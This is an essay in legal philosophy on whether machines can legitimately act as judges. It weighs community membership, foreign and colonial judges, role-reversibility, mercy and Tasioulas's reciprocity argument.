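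Dworkin illustrated this with an imaginary law about abortion. Suppose a parliament is evenly divided, so it allows abortion for women born in odd years and forbids it for women born in even years. This gives each side half of what it wants, but almost everyone would find it absurd. Dworkin thought this was because we expect our government to act on a coherent set of principles, an ideal he called integrity, and no such set could support both halves of the law. Kerr and Mathen borrowed the phrase "law as integrity" for one of their paper's three topics.

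Dworkin also thought that members of such a community have special duties to each other, as brothers and sisters do, even if they never chose those duties. A judge who belongs to it can therefore tell the losing party, "This is what *our* principles require of us." An outsider would have to say "your principles" and "you", as a consultant would.

This is a real difference, but Dworkin's theory doesn't show that it disqualifies the outsider. His model judge, Hercules, has superhuman intelligence and patience. Hercules is a good judge because he accepts the community's principles and can work out what they imply. Thomas Hudson, a practising lawyer, argued in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association that the best judges can be understood to reason as Dworkin said they should. If so, an outsider who learned to reason that way would be doing what the best judges do.

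Douglas Edlin, who writes about common-law judging, starts from Kant's account of beauty. Someone who calls a painting beautiful is expressing their own response to it, but they also expect other people to agree, even though they can't prove that it's beautiful. Edlin thinks a legal judgment is similar. It belongs to a particular judge, but she offers it to a community whose members can examine it and argue with it. On this view, judges can't get rid of their own points of view, so they become impartial by making themselves answer to other people's.

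One of Edlin's examples is *R v R*, which the House of Lords decided in 1991. English lawyers had long accepted that a man could not be guilty of raping his wife, because she had supposedly consented for good when she married him. The five judges unanimously held that this was no longer the law. They said that marriage had changed, and that no reasonable person could still accept the old idea of it. They couldn't prove their conclusion from a statute or an earlier ruling of their own.

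Kerr told Axios that machines can know what is but not what ought to be, and that an AI judge could therefore at best apply existing law perfectly, without moving it forward. If he was right, a machine would have struggled with this case. But the arguments against the old rule were all in print by 1991, and Scotland's highest criminal court had rejected the rule two years earlier. A machine that had read the Scottish judgment could have written a similar one.

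It's harder to say whether people should have accepted the ruling from a machine. The judges were telling the English what the English now thought about marriage, and it seems reasonable to expect whoever does that to live among them. But all five judges were men, and they knew about the wrong done to wives only from listening to other people. Belonging to the community perhaps gave them a better right to say "we", but it didn't give them the experience that mattered most in this case.

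### Answering to fellow citizens

In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the philosopher of criminal law Antony Duff argues that we are responsible *for* something *to* someone, which gives us a reason to care who is asking for an explanation. A lecturer who turns up drunk must answer to her students and her university, but she may owe her dentist no explanation, even if he has heard about it and is rightly appalled.

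Duff thinks crimes are wrongs for which we must answer to our fellow citizens. A burglar wrongs the people whose house he breaks into, but the burglary is everyone's business in a way that a broken promise to a friend isn't. At trial, the court calls the burglar to answer for it, and if he is guilty, the court convicts him and so tells him on the citizens' behalf that he did wrong. This fits the third premise better than anything in Dworkin does, because it explains why a court with no connection to the citizens would, like the dentist, have no standing to demand an answer, even if all its opinions were right.

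The argument does not cover all adjudication. When two shipping companies disagree about who pays for damaged cargo, neither is answering to the public for a wrong. They want someone to settle the dispute, and they often choose a private arbitrator from a third country.

Even in a criminal trial, Duff's argument applies more directly to the court than to the judge. When an Ohio court convicts a burglar, he answers to the people of Ohio because the court is theirs. They set it up, pay for it and can change its laws. It would still be their court if the judge were a citizen only of Norway. Duff also argues that a state can lose its standing to try people if it has unjustly shut them out of the life of the community while demanding that they obey its laws. Appointing a judge who is a citizen would not restore that standing.

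### Letting the public write the rules

In *The Internet, Democracy, and Misinformation* (2025), Robert Post, a law professor at Yale, uses ideas like these to argue that AI decisions about removing social media content can't have the authority of law. He thinks law depends on judgment, and judgment depends on sharing a community. Facebook took down 151.9 million items in the first quarter of 2022, and users appealed about 2.6 million of the removals. No court could handle so many cases, so companies let AI decide most of them. Post compares an AI with jurors who commission an opinion poll to decide whether a driver acted reasonably. They would learn what people think about the driver, but the law requires jurors to decide for themselves.

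Post says judges must be "representative figures" who commit themselves to the community that their judgments help to shape. He then writes that "AI cannot be a member of any human community," but he doesn't argue for this at any length, and his own account of judges makes it less obvious. A newcomer can commit to a community. If commitment is what matters, we need to know whether a machine could make one, and that depends on what machines can do.

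Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, builds on Post's claim in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). He says that AI has a "political community deficit" because it works from statistical patterns and can't take part in the public arguments that give law its authority. His main example is Delphi, a program that researchers trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from people across the United States. When someone asked whether they could kill a tyrant, Delphi answered that it was wrong, but it changed its answer to okay when they capitalized "Tyrant".

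This was an embarrassing mistake, but it has little to do with community. A judge who changed her ruling because of a capital letter would be a bad judge wherever she came from. Delphi was also a much weaker system than today's language models, so Abiri's case has to rest on his general claim that calculation can't amount to taking part in a community.

Abiri expects AI to hold a great deal of authority, in companies as well as governments. Rather than reject all such authority, he asks how the public could make it more legitimate. He starts from Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic. The company writes a list of principles in ordinary language, and a model learns to criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit them. Then an AI compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the developers train the model on those choices. Abiri likes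 that anyone can read the principles, but he objects that a private company chose them.

He wants the public to write them instead. After a campaign to teach people about AI, citizens would propose principles at hearings and online. A small group of experts and representatives would then draft the text, partly in private so that they could bargain, and the public would have to approve it, for example in a referendum. Each country could have its own constitution, and every powerful model used there would have to be trained on it.

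An "AI Court" would hear complaints that a system had broken one of the principles. For example, if a bank's model turned down qualified borrowers from minority neighbourhoods, the court could rule that this was unfair discrimination, and developers would use the ruling to train later models. Governments could shield companies that comply from some lawsuits, or fine those that don't. Independent auditors would check the models.

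In this scheme, the machine never joins the community, but Abiri hopes that having the community write its rules will partly make up for this. But the public already helps shape the rules that human judges apply, through the parliaments it elects. If a decision gets enough authority from rules that the public wrote, a human judge never needed to be a member, and the third premise is false. If it doesn't, a public constitution won't make up for the machine's lack of membership.

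Abiri could fairly reply that authority comes in degrees. He claims only to reduce the deficit, and concedes that his proposal can't "fully resolve the judgment issue". Someone who lost a case to a publicly trained machine could at least see which principle had counted against them and campaign to change it, so they would be in a better position than someone who lost to a machine that followed one company's preferences.

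Abiri also worries that a small country may be unable to make large AI companies follow its constitution, and might have to take whatever model they offered. Some small countries already bring in judges from abroad.

### Gandhi's judge

In March 1922, Mohandas Gandhi stood trial for sedition in Ahmedabad over articles he had written against British rule. The judge, Robert Broomfield, was an Englishman. Gandhi pleaded guilty and told Broomfield that he should either resign or, if he believed in the law, impose the severest penalty. Broomfield replied courteously that "in the eyes of millions of your countrymen" Gandhi was a great patriot and a great leader. He then sentenced Gandhi to six years in prison and explained his reasons.

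Broomfield was clearly able to judge Gandhi. He knew the law, understood Gandhi, and gave reasons that Gandhi could follow. Afrouzi makes the general point in a footnote, as the first of three replies to Kerr and Mathen. He writes that membership "is not a constraint on the capacity to judge (think colonial courts and judges)."

The reply works if Kerr and Mathen meant that an outsider is unable to judge. But they could have meant that an outsider lacks the right to judge, and in that case Broomfield's example supports them. His phrase "your countrymen" put Gandhi in one community and himself in another. He could tell Gandhi what the law was and why it required a prison sentence, but he couldn't truthfully say that they shared that law as fellow citizens.

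So a colonial judge can have every ability a judge needs and still have no right to judge. This helps Kerr and Mathen explain why ability isn't enough, but it doesn't yet show that the problem was Broomfield's nationality.

The case that Broomfield used as a guide to Gandhi's sentence suggests that the trouble with the trial wasn't simply that a foreigner decided it. In 1908 the nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak had also received six years for sedition, after a trial in Bombay. The judge, Dinshaw Davar, was an Indian who had once represented Tilak as a barrister. If a foreign judge were the only problem, Tilak's trial should have been much more legitimate than Gandhi's, but few of Tilak's supporters thought so. Britain ruled India without the consent of its people, and an Indian judge who enforced British rule exercised the same unwelcome power as an English one.

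### Judges who were invited

After Britain handed Hong Kong back to China in 1997, the territory set up its own Court of Final Appeal. Hong Kong's Basic Law, which serves as its constitution, allows the court to invite judges from other common-law countries. Five judges usually hear a case, and one of them has often been a retired or serving judge from Britain, Australia or Canada. The British judges did much the same work as a colonial judge would have done, but they came at Hong Kong's invitation.

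It is fair to ask who invited the foreign judges. China's legislature passed the Basic Law in 1990, and the people of Hong Kong never voted on it. Someone who doubts that Beijing could speak for them then may have doubts about the foreign judges too. But again, these doubts would be about who authorised the judges, and the judges' membership of the community wouldn't settle them.

Hong Kong's Basic Law contains a membership condition, but only for the top judicial posts. The Chief Justice, for example, must be a Chinese citizen with no right of abode in any foreign country. That suggests a compromise many communities might accept, in which outsiders help decide cases and an insider runs the court.

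Several small, independent countries in the Pacific rely on foreign judges much more heavily. Anna Dziedzic studied nine of them in *Foreign Judges in the Pacific* (2021) and found that most judges on their higher courts were foreigners, often from Australia or New Zealand. They have practical reasons for this, since a country with ten thousand people may not have enough senior lawyers to fill a court, and those it does have may be related to the parties.

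New Zealanders have long sat on Samoa's Court of Appeal, but Samoans decide disputes about customary land and family titles in a separate court. This seems to support the membership condition. The arrangement may exist partly because an outsider would struggle with the history of a village's titles. But even if a foreigner studied that history for years, many Samoans might still feel that it wasn't her place to decide who should lead a Samoan family. If so, they accept something like Kerr and Mathen's third premise for the disputes closest to their way of life, but not for cases about contracts or assaults.

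Foreign judges are also vulnerable in a way that local ones aren't, because a government can cancel their visas. In January 2014 the government of Nauru dismissed and deported its Australian magistrate and cancelled the visa of its Chief Justice, also an Australian. This vulnerability is a reason to prefer judges from the community, even if outsiders have every right to sit. The same worry applies more strongly to a machine, since a government that disliked its rulings might be able to switch it off or have it retrained.

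Yet foreigners can sometimes resist pressure better, because they have somewhere else to go. In 2022 two serving judges of the UK Supreme Court resigned from Hong Kong's court. One of them, Lord Reed, said they couldn't stay without appearing to endorse a government that had departed from values of political freedom. Part of what they had given the court was their reputation as independent outsiders, which they could withdraw by resigning.

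International tribunals go furthest in using judges from outside the community. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, went on trial in The Hague in 1996 for crimes committed during the war in Bosnia. His judges were an American, an Australian and a Malaysian. It was important that they came from outside the community where the crimes took place, because that community had split into armed groups, and a judge from any of them would have looked like an enemy or an ally. In answer to such cases, Duff suggests that people who commit crimes against humanity may have to answer to humanity as a whole, so that judges from anywhere could speak for the community that matters.

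States still like to have one of their nationals on the bench. A country with a case before the International Court of Justice may choose an extra judge for that case if none of the judges is its national. The extra judge need not be a national but often is. One judge can't control the outcome, but it means someone on the court understands the country's point of view.

### What the invited judge does to the argument

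Afrouzi's second reply is that he isn't convinced *human* judges should have to belong to the community they judge. He also warns against exaggerating the standards we hold people to in order to show that AI falls short of them. The example of the invited judges supports his view. If membership were strictly necessary, Samoa's Court of Appeal would have had no right to decide most of its cases, and hardly anyone believes that.

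Kerr and Mathen could loosen the condition and say that a judge needn't be a member as long as the members have properly authorised her. This explains the difference between Broomfield and the New Zealanders in Samoa, and the dinner guest needed authorisation too. But the looser condition doesn't exclude machines. If the people of Ohio voted to let a machine decide parking disputes, they would have authorised it as clearly as Samoa has authorised anyone. If authorisation isn't enough to make a judge legitimate, the missing condition has to be one that the New Zealanders meet and the machine doesn't.

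Membership may matter only as a means to something else. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), Afrouzi discusses a different requirement but draws a general lesson, that a new technology might achieve the purpose behind a formal ideal without meeting the ideal itself. Perhaps we want judges to be members because members usually know how people live, care what happens to them, and have to listen to their complaints afterwards. A New Zealander judging in Samoa can do all of this fairly well. We would then have to ask how well a machine could do each of these things, and the answers might differ.

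His third reply is that even if judges had to be members of the community, AI judges might still qualify. He doesn't explain how in the footnote, and the answer depends a great deal on which community he means.

### Three communities

The community might be a polity, the people who live under the same government and laws. Dworkin and Duff mostly wrote about communities of this kind. Membership in a polity is largely a legal status that governments grant. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia. This was a publicity stunt, and a certificate of citizenship proves little, but the case shows that the idea of citizenship doesn't stop a government from granting it to a machine.

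The community might instead be a practice, such as the common law, whose members learn from each other how to argue and correct each other's mistakes. Kerr seems to have meant something like this when he told Axios that "Everything is in the practice." He and Mathen also drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that nobody can follow a rule without a background of shared custom. The objections about following rules and about membership then look more alike than they did at first, because someone may have to join a practice to understand its rules from the inside.

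If the community is a practice, it is easy to explain why a judge from London can sit in Hong Kong. She is a stranger to the city but has spent her life in the same legal tradition. This view also explains why joining takes more than information. A newcomer to the bar has to make arguments, hear from a judge that they are bad, and make better ones. Language models now write legal arguments and people correct them, so the models take part in some sense. Someone could reply that they only imitate those who really take part. That reply needs an argument about what the models can do, and the conclusion might be different for the robot from Toledo, which grew up among people who expected it to keep the rules.

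The widest community a judge could belong to is humanity. Post seems to move towards this idea when he traces judgment to a "sensus communis of humanity", a sense that all human beings share. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson similarly praise jurors for responding to the act of judgment "as humans, not as officials", in a passage that Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, quotes with approval. Jurors are usually citizens as well, so it isn't clear whether their value comes from being human or from being the defendant's fellow citizens.

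If the community is humanity, every human judge belongs to it. That includes the New Zealanders in Samoa and the three judges in The Hague, but also Broomfield. Only this version of the requirement excludes every machine by definition, and no human being can fail it. Even then, "humanity" has to mean the biological species, because the robot from Toledo might share a human way of life.

The conclusion of Kerr and Mathen's argument follows only if "community" means the same thing in the third and fourth premises, but each premise is most persuasive under a different meaning. The third sounds right when the community is a polity, because we can imagine telling a foreign power that its judges have no business here. The fourth, that a machine isn't a member, sounds certain when the community is humanity. If the community is a polity, a machine could in principle become a member, and we already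 accept judges who aren't members. If it is humanity, the third premise needs a new defence, because belonging to the same species as Gandhi gave Broomfield no right to send him to prison.

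## Must a judge be open to being judged?

In 1883, British judges tried Indians all over India, but outside the largest cities no Indian judge could try a European for a crime. That year the British government of India proposed a bill, named after Courtenay Ilbert, the official who introduced it, that would have let senior Indian judges do so. Europeans in Calcutta held furious protest meetings, and the government backed down. Under the law it passed the next year, a European defendant could insist on a jury made up at least half of Europeans or Americans.

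The Indian judges were able lawyers who knew India well. The trouble with the courts outside the big cities was that a British judge could send an Indian to prison but had no prospect of being tried by an Indian judge himself.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, have turned this kind of complaint into a condition for judges, which they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be open to the impact of such decisions, and that there should be a meaningful sense in which the people involved could always swap roles. The usual reason for keeping people involved is that experienced humans catch disastrous errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson thought this reason plausible in 2019, but they expected it to "wear thin as technology evolves" and were looking for a better one.

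Their own reason for valuing reversibility is self-government, and they think it has value even if it never makes a verdict more accurate. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, quotes a passage about what each side of a trial should be able to tell the other. The judge should be able to say that we have all agreed to live under these limits, and that today someone else happens to have to answer to them. The defendant should be able to say that we do this judging ourselves, and that today it happens to be someone else's turn. The alternative, in their view, is a public that waits in awe for an oracle to speak.

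### Twelve people who go home afterwards

Their main example is the criminal jury. They think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that anyone invented juries to make judgment role-reversible.

Juries are a natural example of judgment by people who can be judged in turn. A court summons jurors more or less at random, keeps them for one trial and sends them home to live under the same law. A woman who helps convict a man of drunk driving could later face the same charge before another jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe this as a "there but for the grace of god" feeling. Their argument doesn't require jurors to know right from wrong better than officials do. They argue that even when a judge would have reached the same verdict, a jury makes the legal system take account of what judging does to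 people.

From the fourteenth century until 1870, English law took the idea further by letting a foreigner on trial ask for a jury half made up of foreigners. Some of the people deciding his case would then know how it felt to be a foreigner in an English court.

American practice is less consistent. Federal law keeps most people with felony convictions off juries, along with anyone currently facing a felony charge. These people know firsthand what it is like to be judged, so it's odd to exclude them if role-reversibility is a main reason for having juries. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that this is a reason to change the law, not a flaw in their theory.

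Professional judges are a harder case for role-reversibility. A federal judge can be tried for burglary like anyone else, but a burglar could hardly become a federal judge, because presidents choose federal judges from a small number of successful lawyers. He can't honestly say that judging is something "we" do and that it just happens to be the judge's turn. If each must be able to take the other's place, most courts already fail the test. If it's enough that the judge could become a defendant, ordinary judges pass, but the argument can no longer rely on the idea that judging is something citizens do for themselves. So role-reversibility makes a better case for human jurors than for human judges.

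### What reversibility costs

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think their reason would hold even if machines decided better than people. Even if it does, it could still be outweighed. Suppose a county's juries convict three innocent people a year and a machine would convict only one. By keeping its juries, the county sends two more innocent people to prison every year. It could tell them that the jurors who wrongly convicted them might have been in their place, but that may not comfort them much.

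Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend*, asks the same question about the lawyers in a criminal case. He thinks a machine could do all of a defence lawyer's work. He sees prosecutors differently because they can decline to charge someone and hardly anyone can review that choice, so it may matter in itself that a human makes it. But he adds that the benefits of automation might outweigh the loss of a human prosecutor, since a judge or jury still has the final say.

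So the condition applies to power over other people, not to legal work in general, and other considerations can outweigh it, at least when the decision isn't final. If a large enough benefit can justify an automated prosecutor, anyone who thinks no benefit could ever justify an automated jury has to explain why.

### The robot in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants, so they aren't applying a species condition. They care about a judge's standing under the law.

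The condition also works better for foreign judges than a membership condition does. A New Zealander on Samoa's Court of Appeal isn't Samoan, but a Samoan court can try her if she drives drunk in Apia. The Norwegian who applied for the job in Ohio meets the condition as soon as she moves there. The robot raised in Toledo, which has a car loan, at least partly meets it if a court can take the car when the robot stops paying.

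It would also matter who judged the robots. If robot judges could send people to prison but answered only to other robots, they would be in much the same position as Europeans were in the Indian countryside.

Putting something on trial isn't enough to make it open to judgment, however. In 1386 a court in Falaise, in Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child, and nobody concluded that pigs could be judges. Reversibility was never supposed to be the only thing a judge needs, and a pig can't read a statute. But the sow's trial was also a trial in form only, since she could neither answer the charge nor understand the sentence. A parliament could arrange the same sort of trial for a chatbot, so we need to know what it means to say that a judge "could be judged".

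### Judges who could never be defendants

Human judges are a good test, because many of them decide cases under laws that could never be used against them.

In January 1918 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government could draft men to fight in the First World War. The law applied to men from 21 to 30, and the youngest justice was 55. Under England's Infanticide Act of 1938, only a mother can commit infanticide, but men have tried infanticide cases ever since. The three judges who tried Duško Tadić in The Hague had diplomatic immunity, and their tribunal could only hear cases about crimes in the former Yugoslavia.

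If a judge must be liable under the specific law she is applying, none of these judges qualifies. Hardly anyone would accept that requirement, because it would mean that only women could judge infanticide and only the young could decide whether the draft was lawful. A looser version requires only that the judge live under the same legal system as everyone else. The nine justices and the English judges would then qualify, but so would any machine that a legislature declares liable, even a chatbot that wouldn't notice being liable.

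Requiring a real chance that the judge will end up in the defendant's position would give absurd results, because the best judge for a burglar would be someone who was considering burglary. But the lack of such a chance is a serious complaint about courts full of prosperous people. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the town of Grants Pass, Oregon, fine people for sleeping on public land with as little as a blanket. The rule covers everybody, including the justices, but its real targets are people who need to sleep in parks, and no justice is likely to be one of them.

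On the remaining reading, shared vulnerability is enough, meaning that the judge could be hurt by the kind of thing that judgments do to people. Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of the nine justices, was far too old for the draft in 1918, but he had been wounded three times in the Civil War and knew what the government was asking of the young men. A male judge can't commit the crime of infanticide, but he can imagine losing a child and going to prison. Tadić's judges could imagine that too, whatever legal protection their passports gave them.

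This version allows the human judges we want to allow. But it can't explain the objection to English magistrates in British India, who were as easy to hurt as anyone else but were protected by law from Indian judges. So role-reversibility seems to require both that the judge answer to the same courts as the people she judges and that those courts be able to do something to her that she would mind. The first requirement depends on her legal standing, but the second depends on what she is like, so role-reversibility is closer to a capacity condition than Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's line about robot defendants suggests.

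### Mercy

In 2023 Henderson and Brennan-Marquez gave a further reason to care about reversibility, which is that it makes it easier to be merciful. Their argument runs like this:

1. A humane legal system needs mercy.
2. People who could be judged themselves are better placed to show mercy.
3. Nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.
4. So a humane legal system can't hand all of its judging to machines.

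Mercy means treating someone less harshly than they deserve. In eighteenth-century England, a thief who stole goods worth 40 shillings from a house could hang for it. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, sometimes when they were clearly worth far more. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury".

**Automating mercy.** The third step is the boldest. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a lecture in which Brennan-Marquez explained the reasoning behind it. Justice is about what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved, and legal rules can't fully explain it. If a court followed a rule of halving the sentence of anyone with a sick child, parents of sick children would be entitled to the reduction, and it would no longer be mercy. But the lecture concluded only that mercy will be "far harder to automate", which is weaker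 than the 2023 claim and easier to believe. The point about rules counts against a program like Volokh's Hal, which can only apply the rules it has. A language model doesn't work from a list of rules, and it could respond to a plea that no rule had foreseen. The absence of a rule doesn't settle whether it would be showing mercy or imitating it.

The third step also fits badly with what they wrote in 2019. If robot defendants would make the legal system ready for robot judges, then presumably those judges could show mercy. Perhaps by "automate" they mean replacing judgment with a procedure, and a robot that could go to prison wouldn't count as a procedure. The mercy argument would then exclude the software that courts can buy today but not the robot from Toledo.

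Some lawyers doubt that courts should be merciful at all. Hessick (2026) quotes the legal scholar Dan Markel, who thought mercy was hard to reconcile with equal liberty under law. If a judge is lenient because the crime was less serious than it looked, she is giving the defendant what he deserves, which is justice, and a machine could learn to do that. Without such a reason, she is sparing one defendant while another just like him goes to jail.

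Markel's dilemma leaves out reasons that are unrelated to desert but not arbitrary. In 2009 Scotland's justice secretary, Kenny MacAskill, released Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, who was serving a life sentence for the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie that killed 270 people, because Megrahi was dying of cancer. MacAskill said that Megrahi had shown his victims no compassion. Whether or not MacAskill was right to release him, his reason would have applied to any other prisoner who was close to death.

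But MacAskill was a minister, not a judge. An essay for the Judicial Power Project, a British project on the proper role of judges, argues that rules will always apply to some people they shouldn't, and that the executive can correct this through the prerogative of mercy without doing the judges' job. A country could let machines judge and leave pardons to people. A legal system that needs mercy therefore doesn't have to get it from judges, although pardons are rare and usually come late, which makes them a poor substitute for a merciful sentence.

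Juries are Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's best example of reversibility, but they have become a poor example of mercy. A commentary from the Cato Institute criticizes American judges for telling jurors to judge only the facts and not to consider the punishment. A jury that doesn't know the sentence can't show mercy the way the 39-shilling juries did.

The second step is the weakest. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez trace their idea through ancient philosophy as far as Seneca, but Seneca wrote *On Mercy* for the emperor Nero, whom no court could try. One of his definitions of mercy is a superior's leniency in fixing an inferior's punishment, which is nearly the opposite of role-reversibility. The ordinary courts had no power over English kings, who could pardon any criminal. Parliament's supporters had to set up a new court to try Charles I in 1649. So for much of history, the people with the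 most power to show mercy were the least likely to need it from a court. These rulers don't refute Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who claim only that reversibility *facilitates* mercy, but they do show that someone who can't be judged can still be merciful.

Seneca also reminded Nero that we have all done wrong. That better explains where mercy comes from, and it doesn't depend on who can put whom on trial. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, an article in the Texas Law Review, similarly describes mercy as affirming a shared humanity that exposes both sides to "pain, suffering, and moral error". If this is right, a merciful judge needs to know what it is like to go wrong and to suffer, but doesn't need to be legally liable.

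### Cutting the cake

When two children share a cake, a sensible parent lets one cut it and the other choose. The child who cuts does so carefully because he may get the smaller piece. This is a good rule for children, but it no longer has a purpose if the parent buys a machine that always cuts cakes exactly in half.

Afrouzi made this kind of reply to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson in 2023. He accepts that human judges should be role-reversible. But he thinks reversibility is a formal ideal, one about how the roles are arranged, and that we want it for the substantive ends it serves. If a court with machine judges achieved those ends in another way, its judges might not need to be reversible.

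One likely purpose of making judges open to judgment is restraint, because a judge who may face the same law has a reason to apply it carefully. A machine with no temper and no enemies needs less restraint, and we can test how it treats thousands of imaginary defendants before it judges a real one.

Another is equality, meaning that no group of people should stand above the rest. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that machines may do better than people here. They start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that you are unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power over you, even if they never use it, as with a slave who has a kind master. In a free society, Pettit thinks, people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is possible as long as officials have discretion. A police officer who can search anyone on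 "reasonable suspicion" has power over the people he passes, and they know it. They argue that an automated system has no will of its own, so people subject to it aren't subject to anyone and don't have to flatter it, and it adds no new rank to society.

The obvious worry is about the people behind the machine. Pasquale imagines a litigant asking who programmed the judge and what they were paid. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a rule written by the powerful is better than their whims, because people can plan around it. They also want citizens to have equal control over the system and a way to contest its decisions. Reversibility could help too, if it applied to the people who build and run the machine. Just as the child who sets the cake machine should have to eat what it cuts, the engineers, the officials who bought the machine judge and the legislators who approved it should all be subject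 to its verdicts.

The strength of this objection depends on the kind of machine. Afrouzi remarks in a later paper that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson imagine an AI with general intelligence, which he describes as having a mind of its own. If no court could try a judge like that, it would stand above everyone else. A system that only calculates wouldn't, because there would be no one there to hold that position. So the objection is strongest against the machines most like persons, which are also the ones that could most plausibly become defendants.

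Reversibility can even threaten judicial independence. Winter, who compares human and artificial judging, treats that independence as a pillar of liberal democracy, along with equal treatment and transparency. A government that can easily prosecute judges can also intimidate them. This is part of the reason for judicial immunity, which makes judges less open to being judged than other people.

Jury duty does seem to serve one purpose that machine judges would not, which is to make punishment a burden on the public. Jurors who convict a neighbour have to give up their time, listen to his mother cry and live with what they decided. This burden may make the public more careful about how many people it punishes. With machine judges, a county could send a thousand people to prison without any citizen taking it on. Afrouzi could suggest a substitute, such as making citizens visit the prisons, but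 the more a substitute achieves, the more it resembles jury duty. Sparks and Jayaram also concede that people may value certain relationships with those who hold power over them, and that automation could remove these. This is a good reason to keep citizens involved when a court can take away someone's freedom, but a much weaker reason to have a human decide who pays for a dented bumper.

### What a machine would have to lose

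Suppose a legislature takes Brennan-Marquez and Henderson literally and wants to make its robot judges liable to punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined the standard case of punishment as something painful or unpleasant that people with legal authority deliberately impose on an offender for breaking a legal rule. Two parts of this definition are hard to apply to a machine.

The first is that punishment has to be unpleasant. Pasquale doubts that it could be unpleasant for a robot, which might look remorseful on its way to jail, or frown as officials seized its assets, only because someone had programmed it to. His doubt may not hold for every possible machine, since some may turn out to be able to suffer. But even then, if its makers adjusted it so that it didn't mind prison, a ten-year sentence wouldn't punish it.

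When a court fines a company, the company feels nothing, but its owners lose money. If a court fined a robot that belonged to someone else, the robot's owner would likewise lose the money. Pasquale cites a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that businesses might use robots as "liability shields", blaming the machine for what its owner did. A fine could punish the robot itself only if the robot had its own money and some use for it.

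The other difficulty is that punishment has to fall on the offender. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a recent preprint, points out that a model which decides a case today may be retrained or replaced before the appeal. A human judge who learns of her mistake ten years later is still the person who made it. If a model wrongly jails someone and the company withdraws it a week later, there may be nothing left to punish. Also, if the same program sits in 500 courtrooms and one copy takes a bribe, we could delete that copy, but it's not clear that this would punish the program, or that it would be fair to punish the other 499.

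Retraining by itself is closer to repair than to punishment, though it looks like the natural penalty for a machine. A mechanic who fixes a car's brakes isn't punishing the car. Retraining would be more like punishment if the machine cared about staying as it was and lost something by changing, as a person might if they had to give up a faith or a language.

The robot from Toledo is more likely to meet these requirements than most machines. It has one body, one past and friends it might miss in prison. A program that the county rents by the month has none of these, and it would still have nothing to lose if a statute made it a defendant.

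## Does a person have a claim to be judged by a human being?

Suppose a program convicts a woman of shoplifting. She may think the court owed her a human judge, regardless of whether the program could ever stand trial itself. Anyone who defends this claim has to explain what she loses when a machine decides her case correctly, and whether she could waive a human judge, since people can often give up what others owe them.

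### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, compares a machine judge to the slave doctor in Plato's *Laws*, who picked up his skill by copying a better doctor's prescriptions. An Athenian in the dialogue says that slaves who practise medicine mostly treat other slaves. They hurry from patient to patient, prescribe whatever has seemed to work, explain nothing and don't listen. A doctor who treats free citizens asks the patient and his friends about the illness, explains it, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

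Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, chooses ground on which machines ought to do well. He looks only at the kind of judging that appeal courts do, and asks only whether officials apply the rules they announced in advance. A machine doesn't get tired or hold grudges, so it might do this more reliably than a person. He argues that it would still fall short:

1. Officials should stick to announced rules mainly out of respect for people's rational autonomy, which is their ability to step back from what they want, weigh the reasons and choose.
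2. To respect this ability fully, a court must explain its decision by the reasons that produced it, someone must answer for the decision, and judge and litigant must both guide themselves by the same law.
3. AI tools have no rational autonomy, so they can't play a judge's part in this.
4. So an AI judge can't fully respect the people it judges, even if it always gets the law right.

The point about explanation resembles Afrouzi's. The other two points would apply even to a program whose rules anyone could read, such as Volokh's Hal. A human judge commits herself to following the law and to this ruling, and because she could have refused, the loser can hold her to both. Tasioulas thinks litigants value this even when they consider the ruling badly wrong. The engineers who built a machine judge and the officials who adopted it are also answerable, but only for the system as a whole, because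 none of them decided that this woman stole the coat.

Tasioulas calls the shared use of the law "reciprocity". The shopper can consult the law when she decides what to do, and the judge consults the same law to decide whether she broke it. He finds this relationship at two levels, among human beings generally and among members of one political community. A New Zealander on Samoa's Court of Appeal offers Samoans reciprocity as a fellow human being, but not as a member of their political community.

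*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas 2022) contrasts judging with medicine. A patient who may have cancer wants the most accurate diagnosis and might not mind whether an AI system produced it. Tasioulas thinks a sentence from a robot judge would sacrifice something important, even if it was less biased than a human's. He thinks communities would have to weigh that loss against the gains in each kind of case, so he doesn't rule out machine judges altogether.

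None of this makes species a condition for judging. Plato's slave doctor is human but doesn't meet the conditions. In a footnote, Tasioulas wonders why a truly superintelligent system wouldn't recognise objective values, which leaves open the possibility that a machine could meet the conditions.

Plato's story also suggests a complaint about unequal treatment. Slaves got hurried doctors while free citizens got attentive ones, and that difference was part of the insult. If a county assigned machine judges to tenants and human judges to companies, the tenants could object even if the machines were excellent.

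### Juries don't explain themselves either

Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, agrees with most of this in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, her reply published by the Australian Academy of Law. But she points out, as Afrouzi did, that juries don't give reasons, and adds that nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. If people accept juries anyway, perhaps they object to a machine judge because it lacks "the human and moral framework that we associate with justice", rather than because it gives no reasons.

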